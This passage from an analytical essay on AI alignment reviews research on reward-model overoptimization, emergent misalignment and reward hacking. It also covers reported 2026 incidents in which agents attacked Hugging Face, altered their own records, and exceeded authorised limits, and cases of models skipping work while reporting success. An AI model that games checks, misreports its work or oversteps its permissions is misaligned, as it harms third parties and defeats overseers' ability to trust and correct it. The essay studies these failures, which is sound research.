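Here R is the average gold score, set to zero before optimisation. The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from the language model's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

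With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of about 200 billion would be no better than taking the model's first answer, and choosing from even more would be worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation, and more training data also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

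Random errors that followed a bell curve would not have made the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues thought the fall came mainly from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. This supports Bensinger's claim, because a reward model is a complicated goal learned from many examples, and it still failed when optimised.

They also calculated what would happen if developers retrained the proxy on fresh labels during optimisation. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, ten rounds would move the peak ten times further out. They didn't test this, and expected it to break down if the rounds became too short. But the calculation suggests that a judge which people keep correcting could support much more optimisation than one they train only once.

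The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. The formula fitted well there too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### Better judges

Later researchers used much stronger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons used to train a proxy from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the best gold score that each proxy could achieve when choosing among up to 8,192 answers. They also proved a limit on the gain in a simplified model:

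gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is how much the true quality of answers varies, K is the permitted divergence from the original language model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, and more data raises it only very slowly. Doubling the limit requires quadrupling the logarithm, which could mean going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a trillion.

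The experiments fitted this pattern well, but over the range tested, the pattern was hard to distinguish from growth in proportion to log M. The simplified model assumes that a comparison tells the judge nothing about any other answer, which is pessimistic because a real judge generalises from what it already knows. It also assumes that quality follows a bell curve, which is optimistic because it makes extremely bad answers very rare. The model places a limit on the gain but not on the possible harm. Aouad and colleagues used no human preferences, and they selected from existing answers instead of training a new model on the judge's scores.

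Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did train models that way in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller language models to imitate its scores, then used those models as graders to train three chat models. Some graders gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

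Every chat model trained with an immediate grader ended up scoring high with its grader and low with the gold judge. Larger graders delayed the fall in the gold judge's scores and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent it. With the reasoning graders, the gold judge's scores kept rising. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the best-performing chat model had learned to write text that misled the gold judge into giving high marks to useless answers. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times but couldn't stop this.

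The same chat model, which has only eight billion parameters, also scored 89.6% for creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5, on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A weak model had learned by trial and error to exploit much stronger judges, though both judges date from 2025 and newer ones may be harder to fool.

This experiment also bears on Barnett's standard. The 14-billion-parameter grader, when given marking criteria written by the gold judge, scored 89.7 for agreement with that judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect. An eight-billion-parameter reasoning grader scored 89.3. But the gold judge's scores for chat models fell when the models trained against the first grader and rose when they trained against the second. Developers therefore can't tell how a judge will behave under optimisation by checking how often it agrees with people on ordinary cases.

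### How far the curves extend

None of these experiments comes near superhuman optimisation. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers is a small search compared with what a superintelligence might do, and the worst result was a bad answer in a chat. The formulas from 2022 predict unlimited harm if extended far enough, but Gao and colleagues advised caution about extrapolating them. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could. They also measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, leaving out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

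That gap becomes more serious as AIs become more capable. Researchers could see the gold score fall because they had a gold model. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge also overrated the answers, and people discovered the problem by reading them. People might not be able to find such a problem in a plan too complicated for them to understand.

But the gold scores usually rose before they fell, so moderate optimisation for an imperfect judge improved the results. This fits the narrower reading of the fragility thesis. If developers had some way of telling where the peak was, they could stop near it, benefit from the judge's correct judgements and avoid most of the harm from its mistakes.

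### Extending human concepts to new cases

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks an AI's concepts need to withstand only as much optimisation as the AI will apply to them. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's argument that people couldn't build even a paperclip maximiser on purpose, because it would make borderline objects that it counted as paperclips but they didn't. Having it ask people whether an object is a paperclip would raise the same problem about what counts as asking.

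Carlsmith nevertheless agrees with Soares that it matters how an AI reasons about new cases. Much of philosophy is working out how a familiar idea applies to an unfamiliar situation, by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. AIs will have to do this often, because they will face decisions that no human has faced. There may be no objectively correct way to do it. For example, people might be able to extend their existing morality in several ways to decide whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, and still want an AI to extend it in a way they would endorse. This is why Carlsmith calls for "human-like" philosophy instead of simply good philosophy.

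He doubts that most mistakes of this kind would be disastrous. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. Borderline cases also often matter less, because they lack some of what people cared about. Someone who values life may not mind much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer counts as alive. That is reassuring about an AI that occasionally encounters such a pattern, but not about one that replaces living things with these patterns because they take fewer resources to make.

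Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. He thinks it could be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, yet philosophers have only a rough idea of where acceptable persuasion ends. A highly capable AI would constantly face this question, because it could predict how people would react to almost anything it said. It often couldn't ask them what was acceptable, because the situation might be too complicated for them to understand or there might be no time. The AI might also be able to predict that one wording would get a yes and another a no, so choosing how to ask would itself influence the answer.

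Like Yudkowsky, Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to be capable of human-like philosophy and thinks the main challenge is getting it to reason that way when it acts. He suspects that ethics may be especially hard to train for, because moral conclusions can't eventually be checked against events the way forecasts can. He would leave most of the subtler problems until safe AIs can help with the research, but he worries that the problem of manipulation can't wait, because those AIs would probably already be able to manipulate the people they were working for.

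## Do trained values hold outside training?

Yudkowsky and his colleagues now base the thesis mainly on the claim that people can't reliably make an AI hold the values it understands. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicted that the good behaviour an AI learns in training would carry over to new situations less well than its abilities would. Researchers have since tested this on a small scale by training a model to do one thing and checking what else changes. More evidence came in 2026 from very capable systems, some of which did things during tests that their makers had not authorised. In each case it matters whether the model misunderstood what people wanted or understood it and did something else, because proponents now stress only the second kind of failure.

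### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of an assistant helping users with Python programs. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the examples. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

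Betley and colleagues trained two models for comparison. One learned to answer the same requests with secure code and showed no general misconduct. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. It showed no general misconduct in the standard tests either. The researchers' explanation was that the assistant's behaviour in this version makes sense without supposing that it means harm.

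If they are right, the first model mostly learned the character of someone who would hand over such code without comment. That takes some understanding of people, so it is hard to attribute the misconduct to ignorance of what people want.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same result with bad advice. They trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers misbehaved more generally. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misconduct than absurdly wrong advice.

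Wang and colleagues also broke the models' internal activity down into about two million separate features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misconduct, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misconduct. Some models' written reasoning even included references to having a "bad boy persona".

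### Traits that move together

One can take these results as bad news about training. A few thousand examples of a task unrelated to Nazis or medicine undid much of what OpenAI had trained into GPT-4o. A company that can spoil a model's values by accident does not control them very well, which is roughly what Soares has said about aiming.

But the same results count against Bensinger's 2023 argument that acquiring half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the rest. Honesty, concern for users and respect for the law seem to have been connected in GPT-4o, since training against one weakened the others. Developers who strengthen one might therefore strengthen the rest without having to list them.

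Wang and colleagues offer some further evidence of such a connection. They used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer and never saw an example of misconduct, yet it developed general misconduct. They suggest that this kind of misconduct is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it, so the little information in the scores was enough to produce it.

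*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes related work by Soligo and colleagues, who showed that a model can learn the narrow fault without the general misconduct, but only if training adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without the penalty, training produced general misconduct, which was the more stable and efficient solution. This fits Hubinger's worry that training favours whatever is simplest. But the simple solution here was a stock villain from human writing, which is very different from tiny molecular smiley faces. The damaged models had bad values but still seemed to use human concepts, as Carlsmith would expect.

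The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and stopping the training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that misconduct is most likely on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training examples, so the effect spreads widely but has limits. Most of these tests also consist of questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a villainous answer doesn't establish that the model would act that way.

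### Repairs that pass the usual tests

The damage was apparently easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues' model trained on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers after further training on 200 harmless examples. Other researchers have adjusted the features directly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), strengthening a feature that bad medical training had suppressed cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%.

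*An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason to doubt the quick repairs. It also found at first that a few good examples were enough to repair a model, but the good and bad examples turned out to differ in length. With the lengths matched, most of the effect disappeared, and models could be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary and poisonous recipes, in which all the poisonous ones were for fish. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they added "in the maritime industry" to a question about how to make a quick buck, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned. When they changed a road trip to a fishing trip in a bored user's prompt, 8.7% were.

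Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations gave a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers as code, the rate was 25%. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, reduced that rate to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the formatting instruction.

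The model trained to write flawed code for legitimate purposes had the same weakness, at least when the researchers used the newer GPT-4.1. It seemed fine until they added a note about preparing class materials to their questions, and then 7.1% of its answers were misaligned.

A developer who ran only the standard tests would conclude that these repairs had worked. The proponents expect something like this, but the misconduct can return without any of these models hiding anything. The cues that bring it back, such as a fishing trip, come from the bad examples and are not opportunities to seize power.

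### Learning to cheat

Developers don't usually train models on insecure code, but they often reward the wrong thing by accident. For example, they may reward a model when its program passes a set of tests, and the model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. This is known as reward hacking. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to do this. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research. These behaviours began at about the same point in training as the reward hacking.

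The most reliable remedy MacDiarmid and colleagues found was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but its behaviour didn't get worse in other ways. The reward was the same with and without the added text, so what a model becomes depends on how it interprets the behaviour as well as on the reward. The remedy works only on a model that understands the instruction, which supports the critics' view that developers can make use of a model's early understanding.

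Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, hinted at ways to cheat, and rewarded it for passing. They measured misconduct with eight scores from simulated conversations and two scenarios. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop its owners from installing a better monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague to increase its own influence. Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt got worse on these measures. Those that cheated after an inoculation prompt scored much like models that never learned to cheat, which did not get worse.

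Jose and Stastny tested whether they could inoculate a model before training that the developer might not control. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and applied the idea to related questions. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the probability that all four runs would score higher than all five would be 1 in 126.

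The model's stated opinion was therefore a poor guide to how later training would change it. Documents did work when they taught something new. After reading documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, models that learned to cheat adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny think the other attempt failed because it had to override the model's existing association between cheating and being bad. This is a reason to be cautious about teaching values through documents, though a text like Claude's constitution mostly asks for traits that people already associate with one another. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, cite work by Kutasov and colleagues in which documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better than examples alone, and some of the benefit survived later training.

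Inoculation prompts can also fail. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the same format as those questions, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. It almost never did so after training with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers used that prompt again. Telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character sometimes had the same effect.

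### Training good traits

If bad traits spread, good ones might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by describing 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and having a language model invent difficult situations in 12 fields that called for them. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these situations, then compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the situations did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

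Another of their models got its extra training only on conversations about health, but it also did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. They also reused the conversations from the first experiment but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead of the 15 traits, and found no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations. The gains therefore came from rewarding the traits and not just from practising on hard cases.

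The model refused 23.9% of the evaluation prompts, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and refusing more can make a model seem better behaved. But on prompts that neither model refused, it still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations. It might also have learned to recognise tests, so the researchers checked it with 16 evaluations based on real users' conversations. It did better on 14 of them, though the average gain was only 3.6 points.

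This is the best evidence so far that developers can instil several values by training on a few, and the restated thesis gives no reason to expect it. The gains are moderate. The health-trained model scored 0.983 on a set of questions about alignment but only 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, up from 0.136 for the comparison model. The two scores measure very different things, but they suggest that it is easier to train a model to give good answers than to behave well under pressure. The traits are also only weakly related, with an average correlation of about 0.1 between pairs of alignment evaluations across a range of OpenAI's models.

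Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to corrupt the model with bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while another model's fell by 0.36. The other model had missed this whole stage of reinforcement learning, so training of any kind might have given the same protection.

Developers are also getting better at fixing known failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes Claude models that worked as researchers and reduced ten common failures, including deception and flattery. The improvements carried over to new tests and larger models. With only about 2,400 examples, the Claude models brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores. According to the paper, these results don't apply to alignment overall, because the study measured only those ten failures. Soares and Yudkowsky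 are more worried about failures that nobody has thought to measure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much more capable model misbehaved, although nobody had tried to corrupt it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. It ran many copies of them as agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, and meant to isolate most of them from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had managed to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

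The agents were trying to pass a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they got the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

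The agents seem to have understood their makers better than they understood the scorer. In the reasoning OpenAI published, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on to pursue its goal. Another reasoned that agents should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused, but a fellow agent then told it to go ahead. These notes are terse and hedged, so some agents may have been unsure. At least one judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. But METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. This is very close to what proponents mean by knowing without caring, or at least without caring enough.

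The investigation had limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The agents had also looked for ways to tamper with the records of their actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The agents' behaviour depended on how developers described what they wanted, as well as on what motivated the agents. OpenAI found that agents in an earlier training run had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around a task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some of them earned rewards for it. If so, the reward described the wrong goal, and training may have instilled that goal. Barnett could reply that developers should have used a better description, such as a capable model's judgement of how the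 agents had behaved. OpenAI's review partly supports him, because its monitoring models identified the bad behaviour afterwards, but only once OpenAI had improved them using hindsight.

The attack is also relevant to the narrower reading. OpenAI reports that agents using an exceptional amount of reasoning effort were mainly responsible, and that some tried riskier strategies as their effort increased. This fits the idea that flawed values do more harm the harder an AI pursues its goal. But the agents were nowhere near the extreme optimisation that Carlsmith has in mind. They also ignored a limit of the kind he hoped would tolerate some error, though he had conceded that such limits are weaker against an AI that badly wants a result.

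Some agents went on to collect access and information that might be useful for almost anything. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested the simple explanation that an AI trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence whoever is judging it. Yudkowsky's argument from instrumental convergence leads to the same prediction, and the goal in this case was only to pass a test.

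### Going past authorised limits

The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity work before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. In some runs Astra continued after an explicit instruction that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its limits but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

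This again looks like a case where the model understood but did not obey, but a model that suspected it was in a simulation would have been right to think the action harmless. The institute said this suspicion might have influenced some of the behaviour, though it still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions. The percentages count completed attacks, so they measure skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.5 may have been more obedient than Astra, or it may have been less able to complete the attacks.

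At the end of September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less likely to stop before finishing a hard task. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within permitted limits (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

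It isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra misunderstood its users. A request to finish a task leaves a lot unsaid about which tools are allowed, and a model that guesses wrongly may have misjudged what the user wants. An inaccurate report of its own actions is harder to explain this way, but it could be a mistake rather than a lie. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. Its testers found the problem before release, so the company can try again. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that to be possible with an AI that could kill everyone.

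### Good behaviour as evidence

People report incidents because they are unusual, so incidents alone give a distorted picture. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested several of OpenAI's released models for honesty, fairness and similar traits, and found steady improvement from o3 to GPT-5.5, although openness to correction remained a relative weakness. Outside testers sometimes find nothing seriously wrong. The forum post *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* discusses whether one such result, for Claude Opus 4.6, means that people are safe.

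Proponents give good behaviour little weight because an AI could be faking it. This argument is weaker for current models than for a superintelligence. The agents in July often discussed their misconduct openly in reasoning that investigators could read, which a careful deceiver would avoid. If bad intentions tend to show up in a model's reasoning, their absence from most transcripts is some evidence that the model doesn't have them. But this evidence will get weaker if models learn to hide such reasoning, and some of these agents were already altering their records.

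Tests can miss conditional misalignment even when a model isn't trying to hide it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of its answers to prompts containing a certain cue, roughly the rate Dubiński and colleagues found in GPT-4o after training on 20% insecure code. If one prompt in a thousand contains the cue, a test of 800 answers has about an 84% chance of finding no misbehavior, but the model will give about 220 bad answers to a million ordinary requests. Tests based on real conversations are more likely to include such cues than tests researchers invent, but they can't include situations no model has yet faced. These include the situation that most worries both Yudkowsky and Carlsmith, a real opportunity to take control from people.

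## Which earlier predictions have been tested

People can now compare events with some of the older texts' claims about what would happen before an AI had a real chance to take control. Nobody can yet check what an AI would do with that chance. Most of the claims were remarks or examples that implied something about how AI would develop, rather than forecasts with dates, so whether they were right often depends on how much a reader takes them to imply.

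| Claim | Who and when | By late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the Earth is "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence | A LessWrong contributor, endorsed by Yudkowsky, 2010 | AIs have handled English well for years and don't control the Earth | Failed on the order of events; timing still open |
| Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task" | Soares, 2016 | Models give ordinary moral verdicts on request, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence could safely maximise them | Partly tested |
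| An AI can understand what people want and not act on it | Bensinger, 2013; Soares, 2016 | Some chatbots and agents seem to do this | Held, in mild cases |
| An AI would carry out instructions like the broom that floods the room | Soares, 2017 | Models usually do what users mean, but agents still game tests | Failed for ordinary requests |
| Training for one goal can produce another | Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2022 | Researchers have seen it in small experiments and in commercial models | Held, in its weaker form |
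| Good behaviour in weak systems won't carry over to strong ones | Yudkowsky, 2008 and 2022 | Results across generations are mixed, and no AI can yet overpower people | Partly tested |
| A future that lacks one value, such as boredom, is worthless | Yudkowsky, 2009 | No AI has optimised the future | Untested |

### Language came early

The remark about English is the clearest failure. Bensinger, who had admitted that GPT-4's command of language surprised him, wrote that it was "fine to say that this is a falsified prediction", though he denied that it showed what Barnett thought it did. Chris van Merwijk, another participant in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, didn't think the prediction had failed, because the comparison with chess allowed for a gap of up to a few decades. An AI that took control in the 2030s would still be within that limit. Van Merwijk is right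 about the timing, but Bensinger was surprised by the order, because AI became fluent in language before it could match people at science.

Bensinger also seems to have been wrong in 2013 to think that programming an AI to understand a request to be friendly would be at least as hard as programming it to be friendly. Language models now understand such requests, while MIRI's writers say that nobody knows how to make an AI friendly. If the writers are right, understanding was the easier task, at least for AIs that learn from text.

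Soares recalled making a prediction that proved correct. In late 2021 or early 2022, people from an AI company suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions, and he told them that these would be no harder for a model than any other sort of question. The evidence for this prediction is his own memory, and GPT-3 was already out by then. Martin Randall suggested that Soares had finished changing his mind before GPT-4 arrived, whereas Barnett was asking what had changed since 2007.

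### Extracting preferences

Barnett counts GPT-4 as evidence against Soares's claim that extracting preferences is "no easy task". He has a good case for everyday moral verdicts, because the ability to give them came largely as a by-product of training on text. But Soares wrote about extracting preferences *safely*, in a paper about machines much more capable than people. *Is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved* argues that if human-like answers to questions about wishes were enough, we could already solve the problem by asking a human, but people understand their own wishes too poorly for their answers to be safe to optimise. The experiments on reward models give some support to this, since models that judged ordinary answers well failed when answers were optimised to score highly.

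The sentence is also hard to refute because "no easy task" does not specify how difficult the task is. It would still be true if a large research effort eventually succeeded.

Soares pointed out that, according to the same paper's abstract, a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. This claim has held up better. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on large, difficult tasks that were hard to check. Opus 4.5 often skipped the trickier parts and reported that it had finished. When the researcher asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. The model may have known all along or noticed only when asked, but it clearly understood what "finished" meant.

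### The broom

Barnett predicted in 2023 that AIs in the near future wouldn't fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron, and for ordinary requests he has been right. He returned to the point in 2024, writing that around 2015 people on LessWrong commonly expected designers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would follow to some harmful extreme because the goal was subtly wrong. Language models instead usually carry out requests roughly as users mean them, and he stressed that this is true of their behavior as well as their understanding.

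Bensinger replied that the cauldron example was meant to show that even small tasks are "unnatural", not that an AI would misunderstand words like "fill". He said it is hard to define a ranking of possible worlds such that maximising it fills the cauldron without serious harm, and he thought training didn't obviously make this easier. Current models don't seem to maximise any such ranking, so their good behaviour doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that developers can get a small task done without first solving his problem. One participant expected MIRI's side to answer that ordinary engineering of this kind will fail once systems make plans that people can't supervise.

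AI systems still fail the way Mickey's broom did when it kept pouring water into a full cauldron. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) uses the term "genie behavior" for cases in which a user and an AI are both trying to cooperate but the AI reaches the goal in a way the user didn't want, and connects it with reward hacking, which researchers have studied for years. But agents also fail by stopping too early. Opus 4.5, for example, was liable to stop halfway through a task and report success.

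### Getting what one trains for

An experiment with a video game showed that training can produce the wrong goal. According to *IABIED Book Review*, researchers in 2022 rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same rewards in training, so nothing had favoured the intended goal. The tank story of 2008 illustrated the same problem, but in the coin experiment researchers could observe the failure directly.

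More varied training levels in the coin game would have distinguished the two goals. Yudkowsky and Soares need a stronger claim. In their 2025 book, they wrote that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" however its makers train it. Neither the coin game result nor the misconduct of current models comes close to establishing this. OpenAI instilled several good traits by training a few of them, which is some evidence against it.

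Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, examined the evidence for "alien drives" in the book's online supplement. The supplement lists six kinds of misconduct: Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people and scheming, several models choosing to kill someone in an invented scenario to preserve themselves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT flattering users after an update, and chatbots encouraging delusion and suicide. Barnett and his co-writers replied that all of these behaviors are distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was himself human.

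They are right that the list is poor evidence for drives unlike anything human, and OpenAI's research on "toxic persona" features supports this. But the list is still evidence that companies don't reliably get what they train for, since no company was trying to build an antisemitic chatbot. And a human vice would still be worrying in something more powerful than people.

They also rejected the book's comparison between training and natural selection. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They thought upbringing was a closer comparison. Someone raised where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too. That example depends on the child's brain already being disposed to absorb the morals of the people around it, and the two sides disagree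 about whether training gives an AI anything similar.

### From weak systems to strong ones

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to stop behaving well when it first becomes able to kill everyone and resist correction. They compare relying on methods tested before then to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) objected that proponents never make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are too powerful to stop. If ability grows gradually, each generation could help make the next one safe. Barnett and colleagues illustrated the middle ground with Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people could still observe problems and correct them.

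The evidence so far partly supports each side, because models' behaviour has improved between some generations and worsened between others. Models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as developers released them, found problems and fixed them. But GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks in simulation more often than its predecessors, partly because it was better at them. All these comparisons come from before the point that worries Yudkowsky, when a model has an opportunity to take control, so they don't show whether good behaviour would survive it.

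One defender of MIRI's position wrote in 2023 that its writers had always expected the hard problems to arise in systems at or above human level, so GPT-4 was little evidence about them. This fairly describes what they had said. By the same reasoning, any amount of good behaviour from weaker systems would also be little evidence, which raises the complaint that nothing could count against the thesis.

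### Can anyone test the restated thesis?

Barnett and colleagues made this complaint at length. They have a stake in the answer, since they run Mechanize, an AI company, and open by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a claim about the results of current training methods, so it should have consequences for the models those methods produce now, even without an unfriendly superintelligence to examine. They point out that millions of people use these models every day in situations that training never covered, and users rarely catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained the models to seem friendly, so the models' friendly behavior reveals little about their goals.

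The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies fit that plan as well as they fit generosity, but nobody takes the suspicion seriously without specific evidence. The comparison relies on everyone already knowing that very few colleagues are poisoners, and nobody has similar knowledge about AIs that could get away with causing harm.

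Suppose one theory implies that an AI behaves well in 95% of conversations and another implies 99%. A bad conversation favours the first theory by 5 to 1, and it takes about 39 good ones to cancel that out. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have some reason to give more weight to misconduct than to an equal amount of good conduct. But weak evidence adds up, and a few thousand conversations would easily be enough to distinguish these two theories. The critics' real objection is that the thesis now implies the same conduct as rival theories until an AI is strong enough to resist people, so conversations with weaker AIs can't test it.

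They add that it took this form only after the fact. They say Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then claimed their theory had always been compatible with both.

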